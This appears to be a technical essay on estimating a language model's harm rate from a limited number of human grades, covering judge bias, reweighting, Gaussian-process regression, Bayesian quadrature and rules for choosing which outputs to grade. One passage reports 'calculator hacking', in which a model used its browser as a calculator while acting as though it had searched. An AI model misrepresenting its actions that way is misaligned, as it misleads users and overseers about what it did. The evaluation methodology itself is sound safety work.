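# Active Sampling for Estimating a Language Model's Harm Rate from Human Grades

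## Estimating a harm rate from a limited number of human grades

The harm rate of a language model is the share of its outputs that a human grader would call harmful, averaged over a stated distribution of prompts. A developer wants to know this rate before and after releasing a model, and an outside auditor may want it to check the developer. Nobody can read every output of a widely used system, so evaluators estimate the rate from a sample that people grade. Active sampling is a family of methods for choosing that sample. The evaluator uses what is already known about the outputs to decide which one a person should grade next, hoping to match the precision of random sampling with fewer grades.

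Most of the arithmetic uses one example. A company has logged 100,000 outputs from its assistant, each with the prompt that produced it, and can pay for 1,000 human grades. A grade is a person's label of one output as harmful or not harmful. The 100,000 outputs are the pool. The company also has a judge, an automated grader (usually another language model) that is cheap enough to run on the whole pool but makes mistakes. The deployment distribution is the distribution of prompts the assistant receives in use, which the pool may or may not resemble. Suppose that 1% of the logged outputs are harmful, though the company doesn't know this.

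### Which rate?

Statisticians call the exact quantity they are trying to estimate the estimand, and "the assistant's harm rate" could name at least three of them.

The *logged share* is the fraction of the 100,000 existing outputs that a grader would call harmful. It equals the sum of the Yᵢ divided by 100,000, where Yᵢ = 1 if a grader would call output i harmful and Yᵢ = 0 if not. The company could learn it exactly by grading every output.

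The *replay rate* is the average of p(x) over the logged prompts, where p(x) is the probability that a fresh answer to prompt x would be harmful. It uses a probability because language models normally pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that got a harmless answer yesterday might get a harmful one today. The replay rate is also the natural rate to estimate when the company wants to know how a new model would handle the same prompts.

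The *future rate* is the average of p(x) over prompts that have not arrived yet. This is usually what people care about.

With a pool this large, the logged share and the replay rate are nearly equal. If the answers are sampled independently, the typical gap between the share and the rate is at most √(0.01 × 0.99 / 100,000), or 0.03 percentage points. With a pool of 500 prompts, the gap could reach 0.4 points, which is enough to matter.

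No such formula bounds the gap to the future rate, but there is some evidence on its size. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that OpenAI's users had held with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and compared the misbehaviour rates in those replies with the rates in real GPT-5.4 traffic after release. Model graders, not people, supplied all the labels. Across several releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

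Most of that miss came from a replay setup that did not match the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the effect of this mismatch from the effect of changed prompts by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. They estimated that even a perfect setup would leave an error of up to about 2.5 times. With an error that large, a true replay rate of 1% in the running case is compatible with a future rate anywhere from 0.4% to 2.5%, and grading more old outputs cannot narrow that range.

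Other evaluators make a similar distinction. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal target as the expected loss over a whole evaluation distribution, R = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where ℓ scores the error of model f on input x against the correct answer y. Because nobody knows that distribution, the paper instead estimates the average loss over a fixed pool. *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider universe, because the interval for the wider universe has to account for which questions happened to be included in the benchmark.

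### The uniform baseline

Uniform sampling is the simplest method and the baseline that more complex methods have to beat. It means picking 1,000 outputs from the pool, each with the same chance of selection, grading them, and reporting the fraction that are harmful.

Its error is easy to work out. If the true rate is p, a single random grade equals 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. Its average is p, and its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent grades add, so the total of n grades has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a fraction divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

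standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 1% and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here is about plus or minus 0.6 points. The 95% describes the procedure, not any one result. If the company drew a fresh sample every week and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A method's coverage is how often its intervals actually contain the true rate.

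So the company finds around 10 harmful outputs and reports a rate of 1%, give or take, with an interval from 0.4% to 1.6%. That is enough to rule out a disaster at 5%. It is not enough to tell a model at 0.7% from one at 1.3%, which is the kind of comparison a release decision might turn on. (The formula is also getting rough with so few harmful outputs in the sample, and it fails altogether when there are none, a case that needs different intervals.)

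Precision improves only with the square root of the number of grades. To get to plus or minus 0.2 points, an interval a third as wide, the company needs n = 0.0099 × (1.96/0.002)², or about 9,500 grades. If it only wants the logged share, about 8,700 are enough, because 9,500 grades would cover almost a tenth of the pool and leave less of it unknown. Estimating the future rate still takes about 9,500.

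Bayesian methods give the unknown rate a probability distribution, called the prior before any grades come in and the posterior after it is updated on them. Williams and colleagues use a standard weak prior that acts like adding half a harmful output and half a harmless one to the data, so K harmful outputs among n give a posterior average of (K + ½)/(n + 1). The prior has less effect as the number of grades grows. With one harmful output in 20, the posterior average is 7.1%, compared with a plain fraction of 5%. With ten in 1,000, it is 1.05%, compared with 1%, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.32 percentage points, almost exactly the standard error above.

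A regression model is a formula for predicting the probability that an ungraded output is harmful. It is fitted to the graded outputs and uses whatever is known about each output, such as the topic of the prompt or the judge's score. If graders have called 6 of 50 answers about medication doses harmful and none of 200 recipes, the model will predict a higher probability of harm for the next dosing answer than for the next recipe. Uniform sampling ignores these predictions and keeps sending recipes to the graders at the same rate. Active sampling can reduce the number of grades needed only by using the predictions to grade fewer outputs like the recipes.

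### What the extra grades would cost

The cost of 9,500 grades depends on who does the grading. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a price near the bottom of the range, $416 for 5,000 crowd labels of hate speech in TikTok comments. The workers earned £9 an hour, which works out to roughly 25 seconds per comment. An assistant's answer can run to many paragraphs, so it could take longer to grade. For a language task unrelated to safety, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports $40.98 per 100 labels from crowdworkers and $68.75 per 100 from local students, who were more accurate than crowdworkers claiming expertise in English. For specialists, *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. The last row below assumes that rate and five minutes per output, but the five minutes is a guess and may well be too low.

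| Grader | Price per grade | 1,000 grades | 9,500 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker, short hate-speech comment | $0.083 | $83 | $790 |
| Crowdworker, pronoun task | $0.41 | $410 | $3,900 |
| Local student, pronoun task | $0.69 | $690 | $6,500 |
| Medical specialist, five minutes each | $42 | $42,000 | $396,000 |

Active sampling is hard to justify when crowd workers can do the grading, because a week of an engineer's time costs more than the grades it would save. The case is strong when recognising harm takes expertise. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses. They were drawn from a group of over 170 clinicians who supported the wider project. Collecting 9,500 such reviews to estimate a single rate, and repeating this at each release, seems impractical.

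*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) points out that manual review of live traffic exposes users' conversations to the reviewers, which can make it undesirable or infeasible in privacy-sensitive settings. Grading fewer conversations reduces this exposure as well as the expense.

### Why judges have not taken over

A model can label a TikTok comment for about a tenth of a cent, so the company could run its judge over all 100,000 outputs for around $100, though longer outputs would cost more. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates every day what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy. Model labelling made this more than 10 times cheaper and about 15 times faster than human review alone. Pinterest still validates the labels against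 the majority vote of three people before it launches a metric.

Several safety papers find that judges agree with people fairly well. Most report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found a kappa of 0.86 on whether a response was unsafe, using 185 responses and one human annotator. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges agreed with three annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other, on 80 samples. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 annotators graded 3,000 outputs, and the kappa was 0.64.

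But agreement varies a lot with the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with explicit material such as violence. Two safety experts who checked 270 responses for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found 26 subtle harms that the judge had missed. Judges also perform worse on outputs unlike those used to validate them, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that they were often close to chance on outputs from deliberate attacks.

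Even a good judge can get the rate badly wrong, because harm is rare. Let r be the share of harmful outputs the judge catches and f the share of harmless outputs it flags by mistake. If the true rate is θ, the judge reports a rate of rθ + f(1 − θ). When θ = 1%, a judge with r = 90% and f = 1%, which most people would call excellent, reports 0.9% + 0.99% = 1.89%, nearly double the true rate. Dobi and colleagues give a starker case, where violations make up 0.1% of content and a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false.

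The human samples in these validation exercises are too small to determine f, the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags. The company's judge would report a harm rate of 1.4% if f is 0.5%, and 2.9% if f is 2%. Among 100 harmless outputs, it would make on average half a mistake in the first case and two in the second, so the two cases are nearly indistinguishable. A high kappa on 80 or 185 outputs, with unsafe ones deliberately over-represented, is good evidence that the judge's scores carry information but poor evidence that its overall harm rate is right.

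That suggests keeping the judge as an aid. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) argues for collecting judge scores on every item and human ratings on a planned subsample, and treating the human ratings as the quantity to estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also combines a few human labels with many judge labels, and warns that taking the judge's labels as truth can substantially distort a failure rate. Human graders also disagree with one another, so "truth" here means the verdict of a specified grading process.

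### Why grading the suspicious outputs goes wrong

Sending graders the outputs the judge rates most suspicious is a sensible way to find harmful outputs, but it gives a misleading estimate of how common they are.

Say the judge flags 2,000 of the 100,000 outputs, and 600 of those are harmful. Another 400 of the 98,000 unflagged outputs are also harmful, so the true rate is still 1%. If the company spends its 1,000 grades on flagged outputs, it finds about 300 harmful ones and reports a rate of 30%. The standard formula gives an interval of plus or minus 2.8 points, although the estimate is thirty times too high. If the company instead splits the grades evenly between flagged and unflagged outputs, it finds about 150 harmful outputs in the first group and 2 in the second, and the plain average is still 15%. Collecting more grades in either of these ways narrows the interval but doesn't correct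 the estimate.

Selected prompts produce the same effect, and the gap can be larger than in this invented example. OpenAI keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced harassment on 21.0% of the relevant prompts in that set and in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies in production. The first rate is about 330 times the second. OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap for its mental-health tests, which it also built from hard cases, describing their error rates as "not representative of average production traffic".

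The same data suggest that the exaggeration is not steady, so a falling score on hard prompts may not mean a falling harm rate. Among disallowed-content categories whose production rate changed by at least half between one model and the next, the hard-prompt score moved in the same direction as the production rate in 7 of 13 cases, while the estimate from replayed ordinary traffic did so in 12 of 13. For extremism, the hard-prompt score was 0.0% for every model, although the production rate rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

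The mistake is averaging the grades as though selection had been even, not selecting unevenly. In the invented example, the company knows that flagged outputs make up 2% of the pool, so it can weight their 30% harm rate by 2% and the other group's 0.4% by 98%, which brings the estimate back to about 1%. Weights computed from known selection probabilities are one way to let a judge guide which outputs humans grade without letting its verdicts determine the estimate.

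Can a rule that chooses which outputs to grade reach plus or minus 0.2 points with far fewer than 9,500 grades, and with intervals that still contain the true harm rate as often as they should? One proposal borrows from research on estimating treatment effects when each measurement is expensive. It fits a regression model of harm, averages the model's predictions over the prompt distribution, and sends graders the output that should most reduce the uncertainty of that average. There appears to be no published test of exactly this method on human-graded harm, so the evidence has to come from causal benchmarks, accuracy benchmarks and other problems of estimating a mean.

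## Computing the harm rate by averaging a regression model over prompts

Suppose the company has graded a few outputs and sorted the prompts in its pool into two groups. Group A holds everyday requests and makes up 90% of the pool. Group B, the other 10%, holds questions about medicines and drugs. A regression model fitted to these grades predicts a harm rate of 0.02 in group A and 0.20 in group B. Both predictions are still uncertain, with variances of 0.01 for group A and 0.09 for group B (standard deviations of 10 and 30 percentage points).

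To get a harm rate for the whole pool, the company averages the two predictions, weighting each group by its size:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038

This is a regression-integral estimate: predict the harm probability everywhere, then average the predictions. Its variance follows from the rule that multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. If the errors in the two predictions are independent, the variance is

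0.9² × 0.01 + 0.1² × 0.09 = 0.0081 + 0.0009 = 0.009

So the estimate is 3.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points. This is about as precise as averaging four random grades, and the true rate of 1% is well within one standard deviation of the estimate. A normal distribution this wide also puts about a third of its probability on negative rates, which are impossible. This is one of several ways in which the model fits yes-or-no grades poorly. Group A accounts for nine tenths of the variance, even though its prediction is more certain, because the variance calculation squares the weights and group A's is larger.

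Real prompts rarely fall into two distinct groups. A Gaussian process, a regression model that assumes similar inputs have similar outcomes, allows the same calculation when every output is slightly different.

### Predicting harm for every output

The company first turns each prompt and its output into a list of numbers x, called features. Besides the topic and the judge's score, these might include a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. The features must take little compute, since the company needs them for all 100,000 outputs.

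Next it chooses a kernel, k(x, x′), which states how strongly the harm probabilities of two outputs should vary together before anyone has graded anything. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the variance of each harm probability before any grades, and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The kernel value is close to s² for two dosing questions with nearly the same features and near zero for a dosing question and a recipe request.

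The company then treats each grade as y = f(x) + noise, where f(x) is the harm probability at x and the noise has variance σ². Gao and Sejdinovic (2025), in *ActiveCQ*, use this model to estimate causal effects. With a prior guess m₀ added, their formulas for the prediction at x, and for the covariance that remains between the harm probabilities at x and x′, are

m(x) = m₀ + g(x)ᵀ (G + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m₀)

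K(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − g(x)ᵀ (G + σ²I)⁻¹ g(x′)

G is the table of kernel values between every pair of graded outputs, g(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each graded output, y is the list of grades, and I is the identity matrix. Setting x′ = x in the second formula gives the posterior variance of a single prediction.

With one grade, the matrices are single numbers. If m₀ = 0.02, s² = 0.01 and σ² = 0.04, and a person grades one dosing answer as harmful, the prediction for that answer rises from 2% to 0.02 + (0.01/0.05) × 0.98, or 21.6%. The prediction for a similar dosing answer with a kernel value of 0.008 rises to 17.7%, and the prediction for a recipe with a kernel value of zero stays at 2%. The posterior variances of the two dosing answers fall from 0.01 to 0.0080 and 0.0087, and the recipe's does not change.

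If the grade had been "harmless", the predictions for the dosing answers would have dropped to about 1.6% and 1.7%, but the variances would have been the same. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the variance depends on which outputs people graded, not on the grades they gave. The settings s², ℓ and σ² therefore matter a great deal, and the company has to learn them from the grades. Most methods of this kind use the values that make the observed grades most probable, according to the survey by Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), *Bayesian Quadrature*.

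In the model, K describes uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, which more data can reduce, and σ² describes randomness that no amount of data removes. Li and Wang (2025) make this distinction in *Gaussian Processes Regression for Uncertainty Quantification*, but warn that the line between the two is often a matter of judgement. For example, if graders disagree about some answers because the features leave out something important, the model will treat the disagreement as noise until someone adds the missing feature.

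### Averaging the predictions

Let m now be the list of all 100,000 predictions, K the table of all their posterior covariances, and w a list of weights that says how much each output counts. For the whole-pool rate, every weight is 1/100,000. Then

estimated harm rate = wᵀm = Σᵢ wᵢ m(xᵢ)

variance = wᵀKw = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Both follow because a weighted sum of jointly normal quantities is normal. *Fast post-process Bayesian inference with Variational Sparse Bayesian Quadrature* (2023) gives the continuous version, where the mean is a single integral and the variance is a double integral.

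The double sum is needed because prediction errors are correlated across prompts. If the model is wrong about one dosing question, it is probably wrong in the same direction about thousands of others. If the company ignored the covariances and treated 100,000 predictions, each with a variance of 0.01, as independent, the variance of their average would be 0.01/100,000. That is a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, so the company could announce a very precise harm rate before grading anything. The two-group calculation accounts for the correlation within each group by assuming that all its prompts share one unknown rate, but it treats errors in different groups as uncorrelated. If the errors in groups A and B had a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero, the variance would rise from 0.009 to 0.0117.

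The average estimates the replay rate if the features describe only the prompt, and something closer to the logged share if they also describe the output. In both cases, wᵀKw measures only uncertainty about f, not the small gap between those two rates.

The full table K would have 10 billion entries, but the company never needs to build it. For each graded output i, it can compute zᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ), the weighted average of that output's kernel values with the whole pool. The list z contains what mathematicians call kernel mean embeddings, and *Hierarchical Bayesian Quadrature* (2026) uses the same list with an integral in place of the sum. The variance then becomes

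variance = (variance before any grades) − zᵀ (G + σ²I)⁻¹ z

With 1,000 grades, the matrix to invert has only 1,000 rows, which is a small job for a laptop.

The estimate equals m₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ(yᵢ − m₀), where a = (G + σ²I)⁻¹z, so it is still a weighted sum of the grades. An output that resembles much of the pool tends to get a large weight, near-duplicates split a weight between them, and some weights can be negative. The weights come entirely from the kernel. Unlike the reweighting that corrects for uneven sampling, the formula does not use the probability with which the company picked each output, so nothing else in the calculation corrects the estimate if the kernel is badly wrong.

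One such failure, which is easy to prevent, occurs when the length-scale is far too short. The model then treats graded and ungraded outputs as unrelated, and nearly every prediction stays at m₀. Gao and Sejdinovic set m₀ to zero, which would produce a harm rate near zero whatever the graders found. Mahsereci and Karvonen describe a variant that estimates a constant m₀ from the data. The weights it puts on the grades always add up to one, and with a very short length-scale they all approach 1/n, so the estimate approaches the plain fraction of harmful grades. Estimating m₀ seems clearly the better default for harm rates, although the plain fraction is trustworthy only if the company sampled uniformly.

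### One regression, several harm rates

*ActiveCQ* was written for medicine and economics, where outcomes are expensive to measure. A researcher has records of many patients, including the treatment each received, and has to decide whose outcome to pay for. Gao and Sejdinovic observe that several standard causal quantities are the same regression function averaged over different populations. Each has the form

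∫ E[y | a, s] dP\*(s)

where y is the outcome, a is the treatment, s is the patient's other characteristics, and P\* is the population of interest. For harm rates, the treatment becomes the language model under test, the patient becomes a prompt, and the outcome becomes a grade. Changing the question then means changing w. The table applies this to the two-group example, assuming for the last row that group B makes up 30% of prompts in deployment.

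| Causal quantity | Harm rate | Weights on A and B | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | Whole-pool rate | 0.9 and 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.009 |
| Conditional effect | Subgroup rate (group B) | 0 and 1 | 20% | 0.09 |
| Effect under distribution shift | Deployment rate | 0.7 and 0.3 | 7.4% | 0.013 |

All three rows use the same grades and fitted model, so a company that learns its traffic has shifted towards medical questions can update its estimate the same day.

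Gao and Sejdinovic's *ActiveCQ* also covers the effect on the treated, meaning how patients who received one treatment would have fared under another. The counterpart for language models is the harm rate of a new model on prompts that users sent to the old one. OpenAI measured this when it had GPT-5.4 continue users' conversations with GPT-5.2. Language models are much easier to study in this way than patients, because a developer can run both models on the same prompt. Nobody can give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point, so *ActiveCQ* has to assume that no unmeasured factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

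The deployment row still depends on two conditions, which the conference version of *ActiveCQ* (Gao and Sejdinovic, 2026) states. First, the regression function must be the same in both populations, so that a prompt with given features is as likely to produce harm in deployment as in the pool. Second, the pool must contain every kind of prompt that occurs in deployment. The mismatched replay setup behind OpenAI's calculator-hacking forecast violated the first condition, and no choice of w can correct for this.

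### Representing the target distribution

The company doesn't need to model the prompt distribution to estimate the whole-pool rate, because the pool is the distribution and every output gets equal weight. To estimate the deployment rate, the company samples recent prompts, has the assistant answer them if the features require an output, and averages the predictions. Nobody has to grade these outputs. The conference version of *ActiveCQ* also uses plain sample averages for the average effect and for the effect under distribution shift.

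wᵀKw does not include the sampling error in the weights, which depends on the size of that sample. If the company describes its deployment traffic with 500 prompts and 10% of them fall in group B, the standard error of that share is 1.3 points. The predicted rate is 18 points higher in group B than in group A, so the sampling error adds a standard error of about 0.24 points to the harm rate. That alone would make the interval wider than plus or minus 0.2 points. With 100,000 prompts, the added error is about 0.02 points.

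A subgroup needs a more complex method only when few outputs in the pool match it exactly. For example, the harm rate for medical prompts is just the regression model's average prediction over those prompts. But the company might want the harm rate in conversations of exactly 40 turns when the pool has only three of them. Gao and Sejdinovic offer two ways to estimate the distribution of such conversations.

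One method is density estimation, in which the company fits a model of how the features are distributed at each conversation length, draws artificial examples for a length of 40, and averages the regression model's predictions over them. It computes the variance of this average by averaging the posterior covariance over pairs of examples.

The other is a conditional mean embedding. A kernel implicitly assigns each prompt a long list of numbers φ(x), such that k(x, x′) is the product of φ(x) and φ(x′) multiplied entry by entry and summed. The prediction, apart from the constant m₀, is a linear function of φ(x). So the average prediction over any set of prompts equals the prediction at their average φ. A conditional mean embedding is an estimate of that average for prompts with a given property z, here conversation length. In practice it is a recipe for weights on the existing pool:

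w(z) = (L + λI)⁻¹ l(z)

L is the table of kernel values between the conversation lengths in the pool, l(z) holds the kernel values between each of those lengths and the target length, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the result. Conversations of 38 or 43 turns get substantial weight, and those of five turns get almost none. Computing these weights also needs no grades, because the company knows every conversation's length. But L has a row for every output, so with 100,000 outputs the company would need an approximation or a subsample.

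Gao and Sejdinovic favour the embedding because they need only an average, and modelling an entire density is a harder problem. Their results support this where the distribution is conditional. After 60 outcome labels from a job-training study, their variance-based method had a mean squared error for conditional effects of 8.2 with embeddings and 11.8 with density estimation. For the effect under distribution shift, the error was 9.1 with either.

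It is less clear that the advantage would carry over to text. Gao and Sejdinovic argue that embeddings work better than density estimation when there are many features, but they list high-dimensional data as a challenge for their current method. They adjust for four variables in their main simulations, while a text embedding typically has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The company can avoid the question by taking plain averages for the rates that a release decision is most likely to use.

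### Bayesian quadrature

The estimator is much older than its use in causal inference. Quadrature is an old word for calculating an integral, and the average of f over a distribution of prompts is an integral. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) describes the Bayesian version in four steps: put a prior on functions, evaluate the function at a few points, update the prior, and integrate the result. The procedure above follows the same steps, with grading in place of evaluating the function.

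The trapezoidal rule is a special case. It results when f has a Brownian motion prior (a random walk in continuous time) starting from zero and is evaluated without noise at several points between 0 and 1, including 1. The posterior mean joins the points with straight lines, so its integral is the sum of the areas of trapezoids. The posterior variance of the integral is one twelfth of the sum of the cubed gaps between points. With n equal gaps, that is 1/(12n²), so ten times as many evaluations make the standard deviation ten times smaller, compared with about three times smaller for random sampling.

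Mahsereci and Karvonen trace the idea to work by Suldin in 1959 and 1960 and by Larkin in the 1970s. Larkin looked for the weights that minimise the largest possible error over all functions of limited roughness. For noiseless evaluations, the Gaussian process gives the same weights, and its posterior variance equals the square of that largest error. This error bound is not guaranteed if the true function is rougher than the kernel allows. Larkin's own outlook was statistical, according to *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (2019), and Larkin used "relative likelihood" for what would now be called a prior. Papers by Diaconis in 1988 and O'Hagan in 1991 made the approach widely known, and O'Hagan's popularised its name.

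Mahsereci and Karvonen give two main reasons why Bayesian quadrature has had only a narrow range of uses, and neither is a serious obstacle to using it with human grades. First, the kernel averages in z have exact formulas for only a few distributions, but with a finite pool they are ordinary sums. Second, computing time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, but it is manageable for 1,000 grades.

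Two other differences are more worrying. First, typical applications involve functions of only a few variables, and Mahsereci and Karvonen say that, special cases aside, the method is not currently a serious competitor to random sampling in high dimensions. Second, grades are noisy. Evaluating a smooth function once gives its exact value at that point, whereas a single grade on a prompt with a 20% chance of harm is either 0 or 1. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents O'Hagan's method with noisy evaluations, and the algebra barely changes, since σ² is just added to the diagonal of G. But if the weights on n grades add up to one, the noise contributes a variance of at least σ²/n, however the company chose the prompts. This part of the error therefore shrinks no faster than 1/√n, the same rate as in uniform sampling. Mahsereci and Karvonen know of only one substantial analysis of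 the noisy case.

None of these formulas requires active sampling. In 2002, Rasmussen and Ghahramani proposed Bayesian Monte Carlo, which evaluates the function at randomly drawn points and then applies the Gaussian process weights. The company could do the same with 1,000 uniformly sampled grades. It could then compare the regression-integral estimate with the fraction of sampled outputs graded harmful, and a large gap would be an early sign that the regression model is wrong.

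## Choosing which outputs to grade to reduce the variance of the harm rate

The variance of a regression-integral estimate doesn't depend on the values of the grades, so the company can calculate how much a grade would reduce the variance before paying for it. An acquisition rule is a method for choosing which output to grade next. The rule in this proposal is to pick the ungraded output whose grade would reduce the variance most. This rule is estimand-directed, meaning that it targets the estimate of the harm rate rather than the regression model as a whole.

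### The value of one more grade

Call the harm rate H and its current variance V, so that V = wᵀKw. Suppose the company is thinking of grading output x. The grade will be y = f(x) + noise, with a variance of K(x, x) + σ². H is a weighted sum of the harm probabilities f(xᵢ), and the noise is unrelated to any of them, so the covariance between H and the grade is

c(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

When the grade arrives, the company compares it with the prediction m(x) and moves its estimate of H by some multiple b of the difference. The variance left in H is then

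V − 2b c(x) + b² (K(x, x) + σ²)

This is smallest when b = c(x) / (K(x, x) + σ²). Substituting that value gives the amount by which one grade cuts the variance:

reduction = c(x)² / (K(x, x) + σ²)

For jointly normal quantities, this adjustment is the full Bayesian update, so the formula is exact as long as the model is right. The reduction in variance equals V times the squared correlation between the grade and the harm rate, so a grade with a correlation of 0.3 removes 9% of the variance.

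The numerator is large when x resembles many outputs whose harm probabilities are still uncertain. A prompt unlike anything else in the pool may have the most uncertain prediction, but grading it would barely change the estimate, because it counts for one part in 100,000.

The company can score its pool without the full table K by computing c(x) = z(x) − zᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹g(x), where z(x) is the weighted average of the kernel values between x and every output in the pool. Finding z(x) for all 100,000 candidates requires 10 billion kernel values, which a graphics processor can compute in minutes. The company has to repeat this only when it changes the kernel.

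### Three rules applied to two groups

In the two-group example, everyday requests (group A) make up 90% of the pool and questions about medicines and drugs (group B) make up 10%. The noise variance is 0.09, the variance of a yes-or-no grade when the chance of harm is 10%. The value of the first grade is then as follows.

| | Grade in group A | Grade in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the prediction, K(x, x) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
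| Covariance with the harm rate, c(x) | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 |
| Variance of the grade | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Cut in the variance of the harm rate | 0.00081 | 0.00045 |
| Cut in the average variance of all predictions | 0.0009 | 0.0045 |

The two covariances are equal because group A has nine times the weight and group B has nine times the variance. The denominator is larger for group B because a grade there is more variable, so the estimand-directed rule picks group A. This lowers the standard deviation of the harm rate from 9.5 to 9.0 points.

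Two older rules pick group B. The simplest grades the output with the most uncertain prediction. A popular method called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) amounts to the same thing when the model is a Gaussian process with constant noise. The other rule, total variance reduction, looks for the grade that most reduces the variances of all the predictions added together. That reduction is

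Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x)² / (K(x, x) + σ²)

or, as an average over the pool, the same sum divided by 100,000. Total variance reduction squares each covariance and then adds, while the estimand-directed rule adds first and then squares. Adding first lets positive and negative covariances cancel, which is right for an average, where an overestimate in one place can offset an underestimate in another. It also means that the size of a group counts twice. Group A's share enters the harm-rate calculation as 0.81 and group B's as 0.01, compared with 0.9 and 0.1 in the average variance.

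The difference grows as the company buys more grades. The next table shows each rule applied for ten grades, with the variances updated after each grade. For uniform sampling, it shows the expected result.

| Rule | Grades in A and B | Variance of the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No grades yet | 0 and 0 | 0.0090 |
| Estimand-directed | 9 and 1 | 0.0045 |
| Uniform sampling | 9 and 1 on average | 0.0046 |
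| Total variance reduction | 6 and 4 | 0.0050 |
| Most uncertain output | 1 and 9 | 0.0074 |

Uniform sampling almost matches the estimand-directed rule and beats both general-purpose rules. The near-tie is partly luck with these numbers, but it also reflects how variance falls as grades accumulate. When a group of weight w and noise variance σ² has a large number n of grades, it contributes about w²σ²/n to the variance, so one more grade removes about w²σ²/n². If the noise is the same in every group, this reduction is equal across groups when n is proportional to w, and uniform sampling produces those proportions without a model. A rule can improve on uniform sampling in the long run only if grades are noisier in some groups than in others.

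Leaving the noise term out of the denominator can substantially increase the variance of the harm rate. *ACE* (Song, Mak and Wu, 2023) derives a similar rule for expensive experiments on people, where the experimenter decides whom to recruit and sometimes which treatment to give. Its formula divides c(x)² by K(x, x) alone, as if the experiment would reveal the average outcome at x exactly. Applied unchanged to the two groups, it would send the first 72 grades to group A, because it treats each new grade there as if it could remove all of that group's remaining uncertainty. The rule with the noise term already sends the fifth grade to group B. After 72 grades, the variance of the harm rate would be 0.0018 without the noise term and 0.0011 with it.

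### Batches, and whether earlier grades matter

Graders usually work in batches, so the company has to choose many outputs at once. The simplest method is to score every output and take the top 50. But if thousands of users have pasted in the same viral prompt, the top 50 could all be responses to it. Gao and Sejdinovic prefer a greedy method for their *ActiveCQ* rules: pick the best output, update the variances as if someone had already graded it, pick the best of the rest, and repeat until the batch is full. In their tests, the simple method usually did about as well and ran much faster. Smaller batches gave better results, which they attribute to refitting the model more often.

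The greedy method can update the variances before any grades come back because, with a fixed kernel and Gaussian noise of constant variance, the grades don't affect them. This kind of "active" sampling doesn't adapt to the grades, so the company can choose all 1,000 outputs on the first day and send them out at once. Waiting for the grades wouldn't change the list, even if the first 20 answers about insulin all turned out to be harmful.

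When the company relearns the kernel, however, earlier outcomes indirectly affect later choices. Gao and Sejdinovic refit the kernel settings and the noise level after every batch. If harm turns out to vary sharply between similar prompts, the fitted length-scale gets shorter, so each grade affects the model's predictions for fewer neighbours and the rule spreads its choices more widely.

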